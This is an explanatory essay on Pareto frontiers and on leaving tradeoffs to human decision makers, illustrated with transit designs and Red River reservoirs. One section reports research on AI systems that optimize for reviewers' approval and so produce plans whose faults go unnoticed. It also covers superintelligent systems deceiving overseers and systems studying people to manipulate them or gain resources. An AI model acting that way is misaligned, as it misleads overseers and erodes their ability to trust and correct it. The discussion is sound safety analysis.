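# Presenting Pareto frontiers to people instead of resolving tradeoffs inside the system

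## What a Pareto frontier is and what it leaves undecided

Multi-objective optimization is the branch of mathematics and computer science that deals with choices involving several conflicting goals. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a reservoir operator who wants to generate power, keep farmers supplied with water and avoid floods. No plan for releasing water is best for all three goals, and problems like this usually have no single optimal answer. The defensible answers form the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no feasible alternative is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one.

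The frontier is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian economist and engineer. In *Why Use Interactive Multi-Objective Optimization in Chemical Process Design?*, Miettinen and Hakanen (2017) trace the theory to Pareto's books and to earlier work by the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881. They credit Koopmans, and Kuhn and Tucker, with laying further foundations in 1951.

Given such a problem, a computer system can either weigh the goals against each other and return one answer, or compute the frontier and leave the choice to people.

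### Five transit designs

Suppose a city is choosing among five designs for a transit system. Its planners have estimated what each would cost to build and how long the mean journey would take, and they want both figures as small as possible. Measured quantities of this kind are the *objectives*. (An objective to maximize, such as passenger numbers, becomes one to minimize if the planners put a minus sign in front of it.)

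| Design | Cost (£ billion) | Mean journey time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 50 |
| B | 4 | 44 |
| C | 6 | 30 |
| D | 9 | 26 |
| E | 7 | 34 |

Design C costs £1 billion less than E and gets passengers there four minutes sooner. Anyone who cares only about cost and journey time, and wants less of both, has no reason to build E, so we say C *dominates* E. None of A, B, C and D dominates another. A is the cheapest and slowest, and each design from B to D is faster but more expensive than the one before. These four make up the frontier.

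The general definition covers any number of objectives. Write fᵢ(x) for the value of option x on objective i, with every objective to be minimized. Then x dominates y if

fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y) for every i, and fⱼ(x) < fⱼ(y) for at least one j.

The frontier is the set of feasible options that no feasible option dominates. Two options with different values are *incomparable* if neither dominates the other. A council may still find it easy to choose between two incomparable designs, because the term refers only to dominance.

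### Why dominance does not rank the frontier

Dominance gives only a partial order. If x dominates y and y dominates z, then x dominates z, but in many pairs neither option dominates the other. Prices and heights have a total order, because one of any two different values is higher. The five designs make ten pairs, and dominance orders only one of them, C over E.

Dominance can't settle any of the nine open pairs, even those that look easy. Going from A to B costs £2 billion and saves six minutes. Going from B to C costs another £2 billion and saves fourteen. Many people would call C the better bargain, but that judgment weighs pounds against minutes, and dominance only compares pounds with pounds and minutes with minutes.

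E is also incomparable with A, B and D. It drops out only because C is available, and if engineers discovered that C's tunnels would flood, E would return to the frontier. Emmerich and Deutz (2024) make the same point with cars in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*. A silver BMW dominates a Lincoln limousine because it is cheaper and faster, but if the buyer refuses to own a silver car, the BMW is ruled out and the Lincoln joins the frontier. Whether an option is on the frontier therefore depends on which other options are available.

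In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) explain why the planners can safely discard E but no other design. Suppose the planners know that the city's rule for scoring designs always rewards a cut in cost or journey time when the other is held fixed, but not how much weight it gives to each. C outscores E under every such rule, so they can discard E. The other designs have to stay because the best choice among them depends on the rule. A city that cares almost only about saving money would choose A, one that cares almost only about speed would choose D, and one that wants the fastest system it can buy for £5 billion would choose B. Hayes and colleagues accordingly define the frontier as every option that could be best for someone whose satisfaction always rises as the objectives improve.

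A Pareto frontier also assumes that people always want more of a given quantity, or always want less. Roijers and colleagues regard this as a very weak assumption and find it difficult to think of a natural exception. Özer and Wolfert (2026), in *Ordering Is Not Deciding*, list several, including noise levels, staffing levels, operating temperatures and completion times, all of which can be too low as well as too high. They constructed six small problems, each with two measured quantities and one or two people, and compared two procedures that used identical preferences. One searched every feasible option for the most preferred. The other searched only the frontiers, and to give it the best chance they included all four that result from minimizing or maximizing each quantity. In three of the six problems, the most preferred option was on none of the four frontiers. In one of those three,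 two people disagreed about the first quantity, one always wanting more of it and the other always less, yet the weighted total of their preferences peaked in the middle.

The transit example can go wrong in the same way. If the national government offers a £7 billion grant that lapses unless the city spends all of it, the city may want design E, which was removed because it was dominated.

The planners can fix this by replacing cost with distance from £7 billion, a reformulation that Emmerich and Deutz describe for engineering tasks with a target value. The frontier then becomes C, D and E. Özer and Wolfert conclude that nobody should filter by dominance before bringing in preferences. Their six problems don't support a conclusion that strong, but they do show that filtering is safe only when less really is better, on every objective, for everyone whose preferences count. Someone has to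 check this before the computation starts. For the two people who disagree, the fix would be to treat each person's satisfaction as a separate objective, which requires knowing a good deal about both of them.

There is little dispute that a choice remains after Pareto filtering. In *Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making*, Wolfert (2026) calls Pareto optimality a filtering mechanism, not a decision criterion, because the choice is underdetermined until somebody supplies preferences. Emmerich and Deutz, who do not object to frontiers, also note that a final decision is still needed once the frontier is known.

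### What a weighted sum does

To choose one of the four designs, a person or a system has to compare pounds with minutes. The most common method is a *weighted sum*. The system multiplies each objective by a weight, adds the results and returns the option with the lowest total. The weights are positive and by convention sum to one. A weighted sum is the simplest form of *scalarization*, the conversion of several objectives into a single number.

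| Weight on cost | Weight on time | A | B | C | D | E | Design returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 10.7 | 9.7 | A |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 21.2 | 20.0 | 15.6 | 15.8 | 17.8 | C |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 26.0 | 24.0 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 20.5 | D |

These rows apply different weights to the same designs. A system with any one row built in would give the city a single design, and the city might never learn that the others had been candidates.

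The weights imply a price for each minute saved. With 0.6 on cost and 0.4 on time, a minute off the mean journey is worth 0.4/0.6 of a billion pounds, or about £670 million. A scores best if a minute is worth less than £200 million, C if it is worth between £200 million and £750 million, and D if it is worth more. B never scores best, whatever the weights, because of the shape of the frontier. A council could more easily debate a threshold of £750 million a minute than the equivalent weight of 0.57 on cost.

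Miettinen warns in *Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization*, a set of lecture slides, that a small change in the weights may change the solution dramatically. For example, lowering the weight on cost from 0.84 to 0.82 crosses a threshold and moves the result from A to C, which triples the cost and shortens the journey by twenty minutes. Equal weights are not a neutral default either, because the result depends on the units. They return D when the planners enter cost in billions of pounds and A when they enter it in hundreds of millions.

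Hayes and colleagues object that engineers who fix the weights in advance are taking a decision that belongs to other people.

### Four roles for the decision maker

The *decision maker* is the person or group whose preferences determine which option is chosen. In the transit case, this might be a mayor, a committee or the whole council. The standard classification sorts methods under four headings, according to when those preferences enter. Researchers in the field credit it to Hwang and Masud's *Multiple objective decision making, methods and applications* (1979). *Mathematical programming with multiple objectives*, a tutorial by Hwang, Paidy and colleagues (1980), sorted about two dozen methods under the same headings.

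The first group of methods is for finding a neutral compromise when there is no decision maker, or none the analyst can ask. One such method takes the best value of each objective separately, here £2 billion and 26 minutes, and returns the design closest to that unattainable ideal. But the result depends on how the analyst measures distance, so it is hard to call neutral. Measured in a straight line, C is closest. If the analyst instead adds the gap in billions to the gap in minutes, D is closest, with a total of 7 against 8 for C.

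*A priori* methods take preferences before the search. The council states its weights, or names the cost and journey time it hopes for, and the system returns the design that fits best. This is quick, but the council has to state its preferences before it knows what is possible. It might hope for a 30-minute journey at £3 billion when no design comes close to that. Miettinen and Hakanen note that decision makers are often disappointed in this way.

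*A posteriori* methods reverse the order. The system first computes the frontier, or a representative part of it, and the council then chooses among A, B, C and D. This gives the council an overview of its options, but it has to compare all of them, and finding them may take a lot of computation.

*Interactive* methods, which Hwang and colleagues called progressive, collect preferences in stages during the search. The council sees C and asks for something under £5 billion. The system offers B, and the council learns that saving £2 billion adds fourteen minutes to the mean journey. It can accept that or go back. Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev (2016), in *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, count it as an important advantage that people learn how the objectives depend on each other and what they themselves want, and may change their minds. The system also needs to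 compute only the options that interest them.

In its simplest form, presenting a frontier to people is an a posteriori method. Interactive methods can be grouped with it for most purposes, because they also let people respond to actual options before committing. The same calculation can be used in both a priori and a posteriori methods. Miettinen and Hakanen point out that a weighted sum is a priori if the analyst asks for the weights first, and a posteriori if the analyst runs it with many different weights and shows the decision maker the results.

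However, a system can compute many options in advance without giving anyone a choice among them. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system that has to limit both travel time and pollution, and the price of pollution credits changes daily. Its operators could compute in advance a set of plans that contains the best one for every possible price, then have the plan selected automatically from each day's price, without presenting the options to a person.

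### Two open questions

The machine seems only to compute what is possible, while people decide what they prefer. If these tasks really are separate, that may matter for AI safety, where some researchers worry about systems that contain *human models*, meaning representations of what people prefer, approve of or do. *Thoughts on Human Models*, which also uses the example of designing a city's mass transit system, argues that an artificial general intelligence with a model of human approval may produce plans that look good to reviewers without being good. The reviewers' approval would then be weaker evidence that a plan is good. A system that minimizes pounds and minutes seems to need no such model, but the essay questions whether anyone can specify a transit system for human use without modeling humans at all.

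The transit example gives some reason to doubt that human judgment enters only at the final choice. Before any computation, somebody decided to measure cost and journey time, to consider the mean journey but not the worst one, and to compare these five designs.

The second question is what happens when there are many objectives or the objectives are unclear. Two objectives and five designs fit in a small table. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) reports that a frontier with five objectives can contain hundreds of options, and that comparing options can overwhelm people with as few as three or four objectives. When objectives are unclear, analysts may discard the wrong options. Miettinen allows them to forget the dominated options only if they know that no objective has gone unexpressed and none is an approximation. If residents along the route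 care about noise, which nobody measured, and E is quieter than C, then E was never dominated, but the council will not have seen it.

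## Reasons for leaving the weighting to people

Instead of presenting a frontier, a city could set a price for each minute of journey time and build whichever design is best at that price. Some philosophers doubt that a correct price exists. Other critics question whether engineers have the authority to set one. Some people in AI safety also worry about how much a system would have to learn about people before it could weigh tradeoffs for them.

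### Whether correct weights exist

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose whether to join the Free French to fight the Nazis or stay at home to look after his mother. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses the case to introduce *incommensurable* options, where neither is better but they are not equally good either. Height doesn't work this way, because if neither of two people is taller, they must be the same height.

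The usual evidence for incommensurability comes from the *small-improvement test*. Suppose the council has studied designs A and C at length and prefers neither. The engineers then find a way to take one minute off C's mean journey at no extra cost. Call the improved design C+. Everyone prefers C+ to C. If A and C were exactly equal, anything better than C would also be better than A, so the council should now choose C+. If it still has no preference between A and C+, then A and C were never equal. With ≻ for "better than" and ~ for "equally good", the reasoning is:

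If A and C are equally good, and C+ is better than C, then C+ is also better than A. So if C+ is better than C but not better than A, then A and C are not equally good.

No weighted sum can reproduce the council's attitude. A and C tie only at a price of £200 million a minute, and A and C+ tie only at about £190 million, so no single price produces both ties. Any other method that ranks options by a single number also fails to reproduce it. Such methods satisfy what decision theorists call *completeness*, the axiom that of any two options, either one is better or they are equal.

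Incommensurability differs from incomparability under dominance because it depends on the council's attitude after weighing everything. Objectives that differ in kind are not necessarily incommensurable. Apples differ in kind from oranges, as Wang points out, but a shopper may still have a definite preference between any two baskets of them.

Wang borrows a model from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. On this model, a small improvement to one option doesn't settle a hard choice, but a large one does. Suppose the council regards every price from £150 million to £300 million a minute as reasonable, but none as the right one. A is better than C at £150 million, and C is better at £300 million. Taking one minute off C would put the tie at £190 million, which is still within the range, so the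 choice would stay open. Taking ten minutes off would put the tie at £133 million, and C would then be better at every reasonable price.

The philosopher Ruth Chang calls options of this kind *on a par*. In *Human in the Loop!*, she describes them as different in quality but in the same neighbourhood of value overall, as careers in medicine and architecture might be. She thinks it is permissible to flip a coin when the options are uncertain or cannot be compared at all, but not when they are on a par, at least if the only reason for flipping it is how the options relate to each other.

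What should people do instead? Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out Chang's answer. When the reasons that the world supplies have run out, a person can create a new one by committing to an option. A council might decide that it stands for keeping public debt low, and that commitment would then be a reason to build A. (Goodman reserves "incommensurable" for options that lack a common unit of measurement, and uses Chang's term for what Wang calls incommensurable.)

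Goodman concludes that there are choices AI cannot and should not make. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces every outcome to a single number. Two numbers are either equal or unequal, so they cannot represent parity. Chang proposes that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for human input, a proposal Wang quotes to criticize.

Goodman's main example is a hiring algorithm that is supposed to treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three plausible conditions cannot in general all hold at once, even approximately. Goodman infers that certain definitions are on a par and that only people can commit to one. This does not follow from the proof, which shows that satisfying one condition means giving up some of another. The same is true of designs A and B, and a council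 can still clearly prefer one of them.

A rival view, *epistemicism*, holds that choices are hard only because the person choosing can't tell which answer is correct. The small-improvement test does not rule this out. Suppose a minute is really worth £195 million, which makes A slightly better than C, and C+ slightly better than A. If the council knows only that the figure lies between £150 million and £300 million, it would hesitate over both comparisons, just as it would if the options were incommensurable.

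In Goodman's account, Chang replies with a case where nothing remains to be known. Someone has tasted both an apple pie and a lemon sorbet, and all that matters is which tastes better to that person, but neither does. Whipped cream improves the pie, yet the pie with cream still isn't better than the sorbet. An epistemicist could answer that people misjudge even their own tastes. Goodman cites research in which people's stated preferences depended on whether the researchers asked them to choose or to name a price. He takes it to show that people often construct preferences while choosing, but we would also expect this result if people were poor at recognizing preferences they already had.

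Wang reports that most philosophers who work on the subject think the difficulty Sartre's student faces lies in the values themselves. Wang counts epistemicism, which Paul Forrester has defended, as a minority position. The examples support the majority view but do not prove it.

If a correct weighting exists, a system that studied the council closely enough might find it, and the case for asking the council would weaken as such systems improved. Many researchers who favour multiple objectives assume that something like a correct weighting exists. In *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues treat the benefit a user gets from a system's behaviour as a single number. They argue that it is sometimes impossible, undesirable or infeasible to reduce the problem to one objective at the time the system has to learn. That is a good reason to postpone the weighting,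 whether or not the objectives are incommensurable.

If no weighting is correct, more study won't find one. A system could still pick any weighting in the reasonable range, at random if necessary, instead of leaving the choice to people. Wang, unlike Chang, sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, though that would seem an unfitting way to settle the student's choice. Concluding that people should choose the weighting also requires either Chang's view that such choices call for commitment or a view about who is entitled to make them.

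### Who may set the weights

A self-driving car's planning software repeatedly chooses a path from a set of candidates. In the standard practice Wang describes, the software scores each path with a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane centring and energy efficiency, then takes the one with the best score. Engineers set the weights by trying them in test scenarios. Much of the engineering literature is about how sensitive planners are to these weights and which ranges work reliably across driving conditions.

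The resulting weights distribute risk, though nobody claims that they are a defensible ethical judgment about who should bear how much of it. If the engineers put a little more weight on progress, the car may pass cyclists a little closer on every journey. Some researchers therefore argue that the real ethical questions of self-driving are in ordinary driving like this, not in rare emergencies. The objection from legitimacy is that the engineers have made a value judgment on behalf of passengers, cyclists and pedestrians, none of whom authorized it.

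Peter Vamplew and colleagues made an early case for multi-objective AI in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018). They proposed treating each aspect of alignment (getting AI systems to act according to human intentions and values) as a separate objective, rather than combining them all into one reward, as was usual.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) make the point about engineers explicit in a later paper, *Scalar reward is not enough*, which replies to four researchers who had argued that maximizing a single reward is enough to produce intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues observe that the engineers of a self-driving car are most likely neither ethicists nor legal experts, and may not bear final responsibility for its use. Others therefore have to decide on the trade-offs, and they need the system to explain which ones are available.

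The paper also proposes a cycle of review and adjustment. The system first learns a set of policies, or rules of behaviour, that covers every way of weighing the objectives. It selects one and carries it out, and an overseer reviews the results. If the overseer dislikes the trade-off, the system can switch to another policy in the set without retraining. In an unfamiliar situation, it might defer to a person. The paper's example is a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory whose software has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the software can't reach anyone responsible, it shuts down the line. If there isn't time even for that, it acts and reports afterwards.

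This takes authority from the engineers without necessarily giving it to the public. The proposal allows the system to select the policy automatically, and the overseer to be a human, the AI itself or another AI. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow. They claim only that trying to oversee it is better than not trying, and that keeping its objectives separate would make the system more transparent.

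Keeping objectives separate lets people inspect the value of each one before a rule combines them, and change the rule later. This is useful even though a system with several objectives and a fixed rule for combining them has, in effect, one complicated objective.

More recent work focuses on whose preferences should count. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that the people a system affects could choose directly from a set of policies. To respect everyone's interests, the objectives must include everything that any of those people considers relevant, and the choice must reflect all of their interests. They note that a formula meant to represent everybody may represent only the average and neglect minorities, while voting on the policies takes time and has well-known limits. They add that most existing methods are efficient only for a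 few objectives, and most research considers two to four, whereas a system based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values would need ten.

Chang developed her account for a single person or authority. *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) applies it to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power, and who may not even agree on what the problem is. If a transit frontier goes only to the mayor's office, the engineers no longer make the choice, but the residents along the route have no more say than before.

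The argument from legitimacy shows that someone with authority should approve the weights. A council could do that without seeing a frontier, by voting to value a minute at £500 million and letting the engineers apply that figure. But the vote would mean more if a frontier had shown members that £500 million selects a £6 billion system and £800 million a £9 billion one, because they would know what they were authorizing.

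Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to weigh the tradeoffs. Wang says that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice back to its driver would be dangerous and defeat its own purpose. People can instead choose the rule in advance. In a liver-allocation study that Wang describes, researchers plotted the results of many allocation policies and left the decision to policymakers. An accountable regulator could similarly compare how different weights in driving software affect delays and the risks to passengers and cyclists, then choose the weights the car would apply on the road.

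### Approval as evidence of quality

The safety argument comes from *Thoughts on Human Models*, which Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant published in 2019. The operators of their imagined transit-designing system aren't sure that it is safe, so they first run it on data for invented cities, some of them outlandish, and have people examine the designs. Every design looks reasonable and comes with arguments and supporting figures. Whether the operators should now go ahead depends on what the system knows about people:

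1. What people would want on reflection can differ from what they approve of when their time and information are limited.
2. The reviewers have only their own judgment to go on. They have no separate instrument that measures what people would want on reflection.
3. A system with a model of human approval can search for designs that do well on that model. Some will do well because they are good, and others because their faults are hard to spot.
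4. A system without such a model knows about transit but not about reviewers, so it has no means of aiming at faults that reviewers miss.
5. Approval is therefore better evidence that a design is good when the system had no model of approval.

Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all designs are good and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 90% chance of being good. If a system that optimizes for approval gets 60% of its bad designs approved, that chance falls to 60%. The reviewers are as careful as before, but the designs have changed. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a student who studies only past papers gets a score that increasingly reflects skill at exams rather than knowledge of the material. They say the reviewers need an *independent audit*.

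The problem remains even when the system has no model of humans. If reviewers reject a design, engineers will adjust the system and run it again, and over many rounds this favours versions whose faults the reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant regard this pressure as weaker than the pressure from a model of approval inside the system, because it acts only between runs rather than throughout the search.

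Another argument for leaving the weighting to people is that mistakes in building the system may do less harm if it knows little about human preferences. If a programming error reversed the sign of the objective, a system meant to minimize cost and time would offer slow, extremely expensive designs, which any council would immediately reject. The same error in a system meant to maximize a detailed model of human welfare could do far more harm.

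A frontier over physical objectives seems to fit this argument well, because the system can compute it from tunnelling costs and train speeds without modelling what the council would choose. Nothing in the search favours designs that appeal to councillors. Interactive methods let the council's preferences influence the search a little, since each request steers the next stage, but a few requests from a committee have far less influence than a built-in model of its tastes.

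The argument doesn't fit this case perfectly. This kind of independence won't protect the council from a bad cost estimate. Journey times also depend on where and when passengers want to travel, so the system may still need some predictions about people. The argument also concerns what a system knows, not only its objectives. A large language model learns from human writing, so instructing it to minimize cost and journey time would not remove what it had already learned about people.

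Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, gave a different kind of reply in a 2021 debate with Garrabrant, arguing that a system without human models is harder to oversee. Shah thinks it matters a great deal for safety that people give a system feedback on how it reached its results as well as on the results themselves, because a system trained only on results might reach them by any process, including a dangerous one. But feedback on reasoning carries a lot of information about the people who give it, and a system that learns to satisfy them will learn about them too. Developers who keep human models out therefore give up much of this oversight.

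Shah agreed with Garrabrant that a system with a model of people is closer to being able to manipulate them, and he would rather see AI systems work on physics and engineering than on sales and marketing. But he expected how much a system learns about people to depend more on its task than on its training method. He also doubted that a very capable system would stay ignorant of people, since it might study them to gain more resources.

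Garrabrant did not claim to know which risk was greater. His main reason had changed since 2019. He now thought that overseers might one day be able to tell whether a system was thinking about people, but that they were unlikely to be able to tell harmless thoughts about people from manipulative ones. If so, overseers could enforce a rule against modelling people. The disagreement is largely about how good oversight can become, and Shah was much more optimistic about this than Garrabrant.

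Whether Shah's dilemma applies to frontiers depends largely on what computes them. It hardly arises with conventional optimization software, which follows a procedure its programmers wrote and can inspect. They can check its results without teaching it anything about themselves. The dilemma does arise if the city gives the same task to a general system that has learned its own ways of reasoning. Asking for a frontier limits what the system reports and optimizes, but not how it reasons, and people who wanted to supervise its reasoning would face the choice Shah describes.

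### What a frontier leaves unmarked

When two options are both on a frontier, they may be incommensurable, they may be equally good, or one may be plainly better. Wang objects that the frontier looks the same in all three cases. For example, one basket of fruit might have three apples and four oranges, and another might have one apple and seven oranges. One shopper finds them equally good and another finds them incommensurable, but neither basket dominates for either shopper. Wang's extreme case is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. If cake is among the objectives, neither option dominates, even though preventing the Holocaust is plainly better.

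The transit frontier has the same gap. If the council considers any price from £150 million to £300 million a minute reasonable, then C is better than B and D at every price in that range, and only the choice between A and C is hard. The frontier lists all four designs without showing that B and D can be ruled out.

Wang grants that a frontier is not meant to settle the choice, but objects that no later step in the optimization can draw the distinction either, because reducing everything to one number leaves no room for incommensurability. This objection is much weaker when people take the later step. Councillors can see that B is a poor tradeoff and that choosing between A and C needs a longer discussion. Someone might mislead them by defending B as "Pareto optimal", but a sentence of explanation would correct that.

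The objection is more serious when the system has to decide whether to consult people at all. Chang wants machines to stop at hard choices. If a machine treated a choice as hard whenever neither design dominated the other, it would stop at all six pairs of frontier designs, even though the council's range of prices already settles three of them.

If the council builds C, the record won't show whether the council preferred C, picked it arbitrarily or committed to it after long deliberation. A system that learns from records of past choices may therefore infer a preference that the council never had.

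Wang sketches, but does not test, a possible remedy in which the system contains several weighted sums with slightly different weights. If one option ranked highest under all of them, the system would treat it as better. If the rankings differed, it would treat the choice as hard. With prices from £150 million to £300 million, C would always rank above B and D, but the order of A and C would depend on the price, so the system could present the council with just A and C instead of all four designs. The council would first have to decide how wide the range should be, which is itself a judgment about what a minute is worth. If it allowed prices up to £800 million, D would become a candidate again.

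## Judgments made before the frontier is computed

Before software can compute a frontier for the transit system, somebody has to tell it what to measure, which limits to apply, which designs to compare and how to predict their performance. These instructions determine which designs the council sees. Design E dropped out of the original comparison because C was cheaper and faster, but several equally reasonable comparisons would keep it.

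For each of the five designs, the table adds invented figures for running cost and for journey times among the tenth of passengers with the worst service.

| Design | Building cost (£ billion) | Running cost (£ billion a year) | Mean journey (minutes) | Mean journey, worst-served tenth (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 50 | 80 |
| B | 4 | 0.10 | 44 | 55 |
| C | 6 | 0.10 | 30 | 70 |
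| D | 9 | 0.10 | 26 | 60 |
| E | 7 | 0.05 | 34 | 50 |

### Objectives and measures

The planners chose to compare cost and journey time. They could also have included noise, carbon emissions or the number of homes to demolish. Adding an objective can put a dominated design on the frontier, as noise might do for E, but it can't remove a design from the frontier unless that design ties with another on every objective already included.

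Once the planners agree that journey time matters, they still have to decide whose journey time to measure. Suppose C and D are fast lines through the centre that leave outlying districts dependent on slow buses, while B and E spread the money more evenly. If the planners measure the mean journey time, the frontier is A, B, C and D. If they measure the journey time of the worst-served tenth of passengers, the same designs give a frontier of A, B and E. C and D drop out because B is cheaper and faster for these passengers. Compared with B, C costs £2 billion more and takes them fifteen minutes longer, and D costs £5 billion more and takes them five minutes longer.

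Neither measure is the correct one. The mean gives a saved minute the same weight for every passenger, and the alternative leaves out nine passengers in ten. The planners could report both alongside cost, but then all five designs would be on the frontier, so the comparison would eliminate none of them.

### Whether more is better

For each quantity, the planners also have to tell the software which direction counts as an improvement. As Wolfert points out, people may disagree about this, because the same quantity can be a benefit to one person and a cost or a risk to another. Suppose the city can stop the trains at any hour from 8 p.m. to 2 a.m., and the hour makes no difference to cost or journey time. Late-shift workers always want the trains to run later, and residents beside the line always want them to stop earlier. Each group's satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1, might look like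 this:

| Closing time | Workers | Residents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 p.m. | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 p.m. | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 a.m. | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The workers gain most from the first few extra hours, and the residents mind the last few most. (If closing time is h hours after 8 p.m., the workers' score is 1 − (1 − h/6)² and the residents' is 1 − (h/6)².) Closing at 2 a.m. dominates every other time if the software treats later as better, and closing at 8 p.m. does if it treats earlier as better. Closing at 11 p.m. is on neither frontier, although it has the highest combined score.

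Özer and Wolfert gave two examples of such a disagreement that differ only in the shape of people's preferences. In both, the two people share a target for a second quantity. If their satisfaction with the disputed quantity changes at a steady rate, and one person's satisfaction counts for more, the option with the highest total satisfaction is on one of the four possible frontiers. If the rate varies, as it does for closing times, that option is on none of the four, even though neither person has changed sides.

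This result depends on adding one person's satisfaction to another's, which not everyone accepts. Another of their problems avoids that objection because it involves only one person, who has an ideal value for each of two quantities. The feasible combinations fill a disc, and the four frontiers together make up its edge. The person's ideal combination is inside the disc, so it is not on any of the frontiers.

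The planners could apply the repair that worked for the £7 billion grant and restate closing time as distance from 11 p.m., but to find that target they would first have to learn both groups' preferences and decide how much each group counts. If the residents count double, the target moves to 10 p.m. The planners would therefore need to know, before the search, the preferences that an a posteriori method collects after it.

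An easier fix is to enter closing time twice, once as hours of service to maximize and once as hours of evening noise to minimize. No closing time then dominates another, so 11 p.m. stays available. The planners have to know whether each group prefers earlier or later closing, but they don't need scores or weights. However, the council gets a longer list and has to choose the hour itself.

Özer and Wolfert argue that modelling everyone's preferences before the search requires no more information than a complete procedure for choosing from a frontier afterwards. That holds in their comparison, where both procedures used full preference curves. A council that picks design C from a set of four supplies far less information, because it never has to say how satisfied it would be with a 47-minute journey.

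### Limits, candidates and time horizons

Planners can treat a quantity as something to trade or as a fixed limit. If the finance department sets a ceiling of £5 billion, only A and B remain. The council learns that going from £2 billion to £4 billion saves six minutes, but not that another £2 billion would save fourteen more. The ceiling removes no real option if the law forbids the city to borrow more, but if it only reflects a preference for low debt, the council might have accepted more debt to save the fourteen minutes. The same distinction applies to the dose limits that hospitals write into radiotherapy templates.

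Somebody also has to supply the candidates or write the rules that software uses to generate them. Suppose a sixth design, F, combines bus lanes with a congestion charge, costs £3 billion and cuts the mean journey to 29 minutes. F dominates B, C and E, which leaves a frontier of A, F and D. A team of railway engineers might never propose F, and no computation on the other five designs would reveal that it was missing.

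The time horizon can also change the frontier. If the planners add ten years of running costs to the building costs, the frontier is still A, B, C and D. If they add thirty years, A costs £9.5 billion in total and drops out, because B, C and E are all cheaper and faster. E returns, because at £8.5 billion it is now cheaper than C at £9 billion. A discount rate, which gives later costs less weight, would reduce the effect of the longer horizon, but someone has to choose that rate too.

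Journey times come from simulations, and the people who build them decide what to simplify. The 2017 conference abstract *How should epistemic uncertainty in modelling water resources management problems shape evaluations* gives two examples of such decisions in reservoir planning: which formula to use for evaporation, and whether to model a region's separate stores of water as one.

The planners also have to reduce uncertain results to single figures. C's £6 billion might be an average, with a 90% chance that it costs £5.5 billion and a 10% chance that the tunnels hit bad ground and it costs £10.5 billion. If E will certainly cost £7 billion, C is cheaper on average but £3.5 billion more expensive in the worst case. A planner who compares worst cases would therefore put E back on the frontier.

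### Four frontiers for one river

Quinn, Reed and colleagues, in *Rival framings* (2017), tested how much such choices matter for the four largest reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin. Full reservoirs generate more electricity but leave less room to catch floodwater before it reaches Hanoi, and farms need water as well. The researchers computed a separate frontier for each of four mathematical versions of these goals:

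- The worst-case version judged each operating policy by the worst of 50 simulated 20-year periods.
- The bad-year version used 1,000 simulated single years and judged policies by a one-in-a-hundred bad year.
- The average version used averages for everything except the peak flood.
- The last version added the variation in hydropower from year to year to the average version.

The worst-case version was meant to be highly cautious. Vietnam's agriculture ministry wanted conservative policies, and the national flood committee suggested a damage score that climbs steeply once the river at Hanoi passes 11.25 metres. The dikes there are 13.4 metres high. Yet several policies on the resulting frontier would have let a hundred-year flood over the dikes, while the policies as a group did well on hydropower.

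The cause was that the researchers averaged the damage within each 20-year period before picking the worst period, so dry years could offset a catastrophic one. Many small floods could also score the same as a single large one. When they reran the policies on a hundred times as many simulated river flows, the flood scores got worse and the ranking of the policies changed. The worst case has no natural limit here, because a larger sample usually contains a worse flood.

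In the bad-year version, the researchers made the peak water level a separate objective and required it to stay below the top of the dikes. The resulting policies protected Hanoi from the hundred-year flood in both sets of simulations but produced less hydropower in an average year. Adding another objective, how long the river stays high, revealed a conflict that was not visible in the single damage score. To keep the peak down, operators have to let the river run moderately high for longer, which puts sustained pressure on the dikes.

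Officials had helped choose the objectives, so the engineers had not overstepped their authority. Quinn and colleagues conclude that analysts can't always know in advance what an objective will do, and should compare several versions. This is a stronger point than the complaint that experts choose objectives without permission, because even people with the right to choose may need to see a frontier before they know whether they have described what they want.

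Sometimes the choice of summary makes little difference. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) sets out conditions under which different measures of robustness (how well an option holds up across possible futures) agree or disagree about which option is better, and tests this framework on cases from Australia, Italy and the Netherlands.

Other analysts try not to favour any particular future. They vary conditions such as rainfall and population growth independently and treat no combination as more likely than another. But somebody still has to choose the ranges, and in reality the conditions may move together. For these reasons, Quinn and colleagues later questioned whether such an analysis is neutral, according to the earth science magazine Eos.

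### Rudner and Jeffrey

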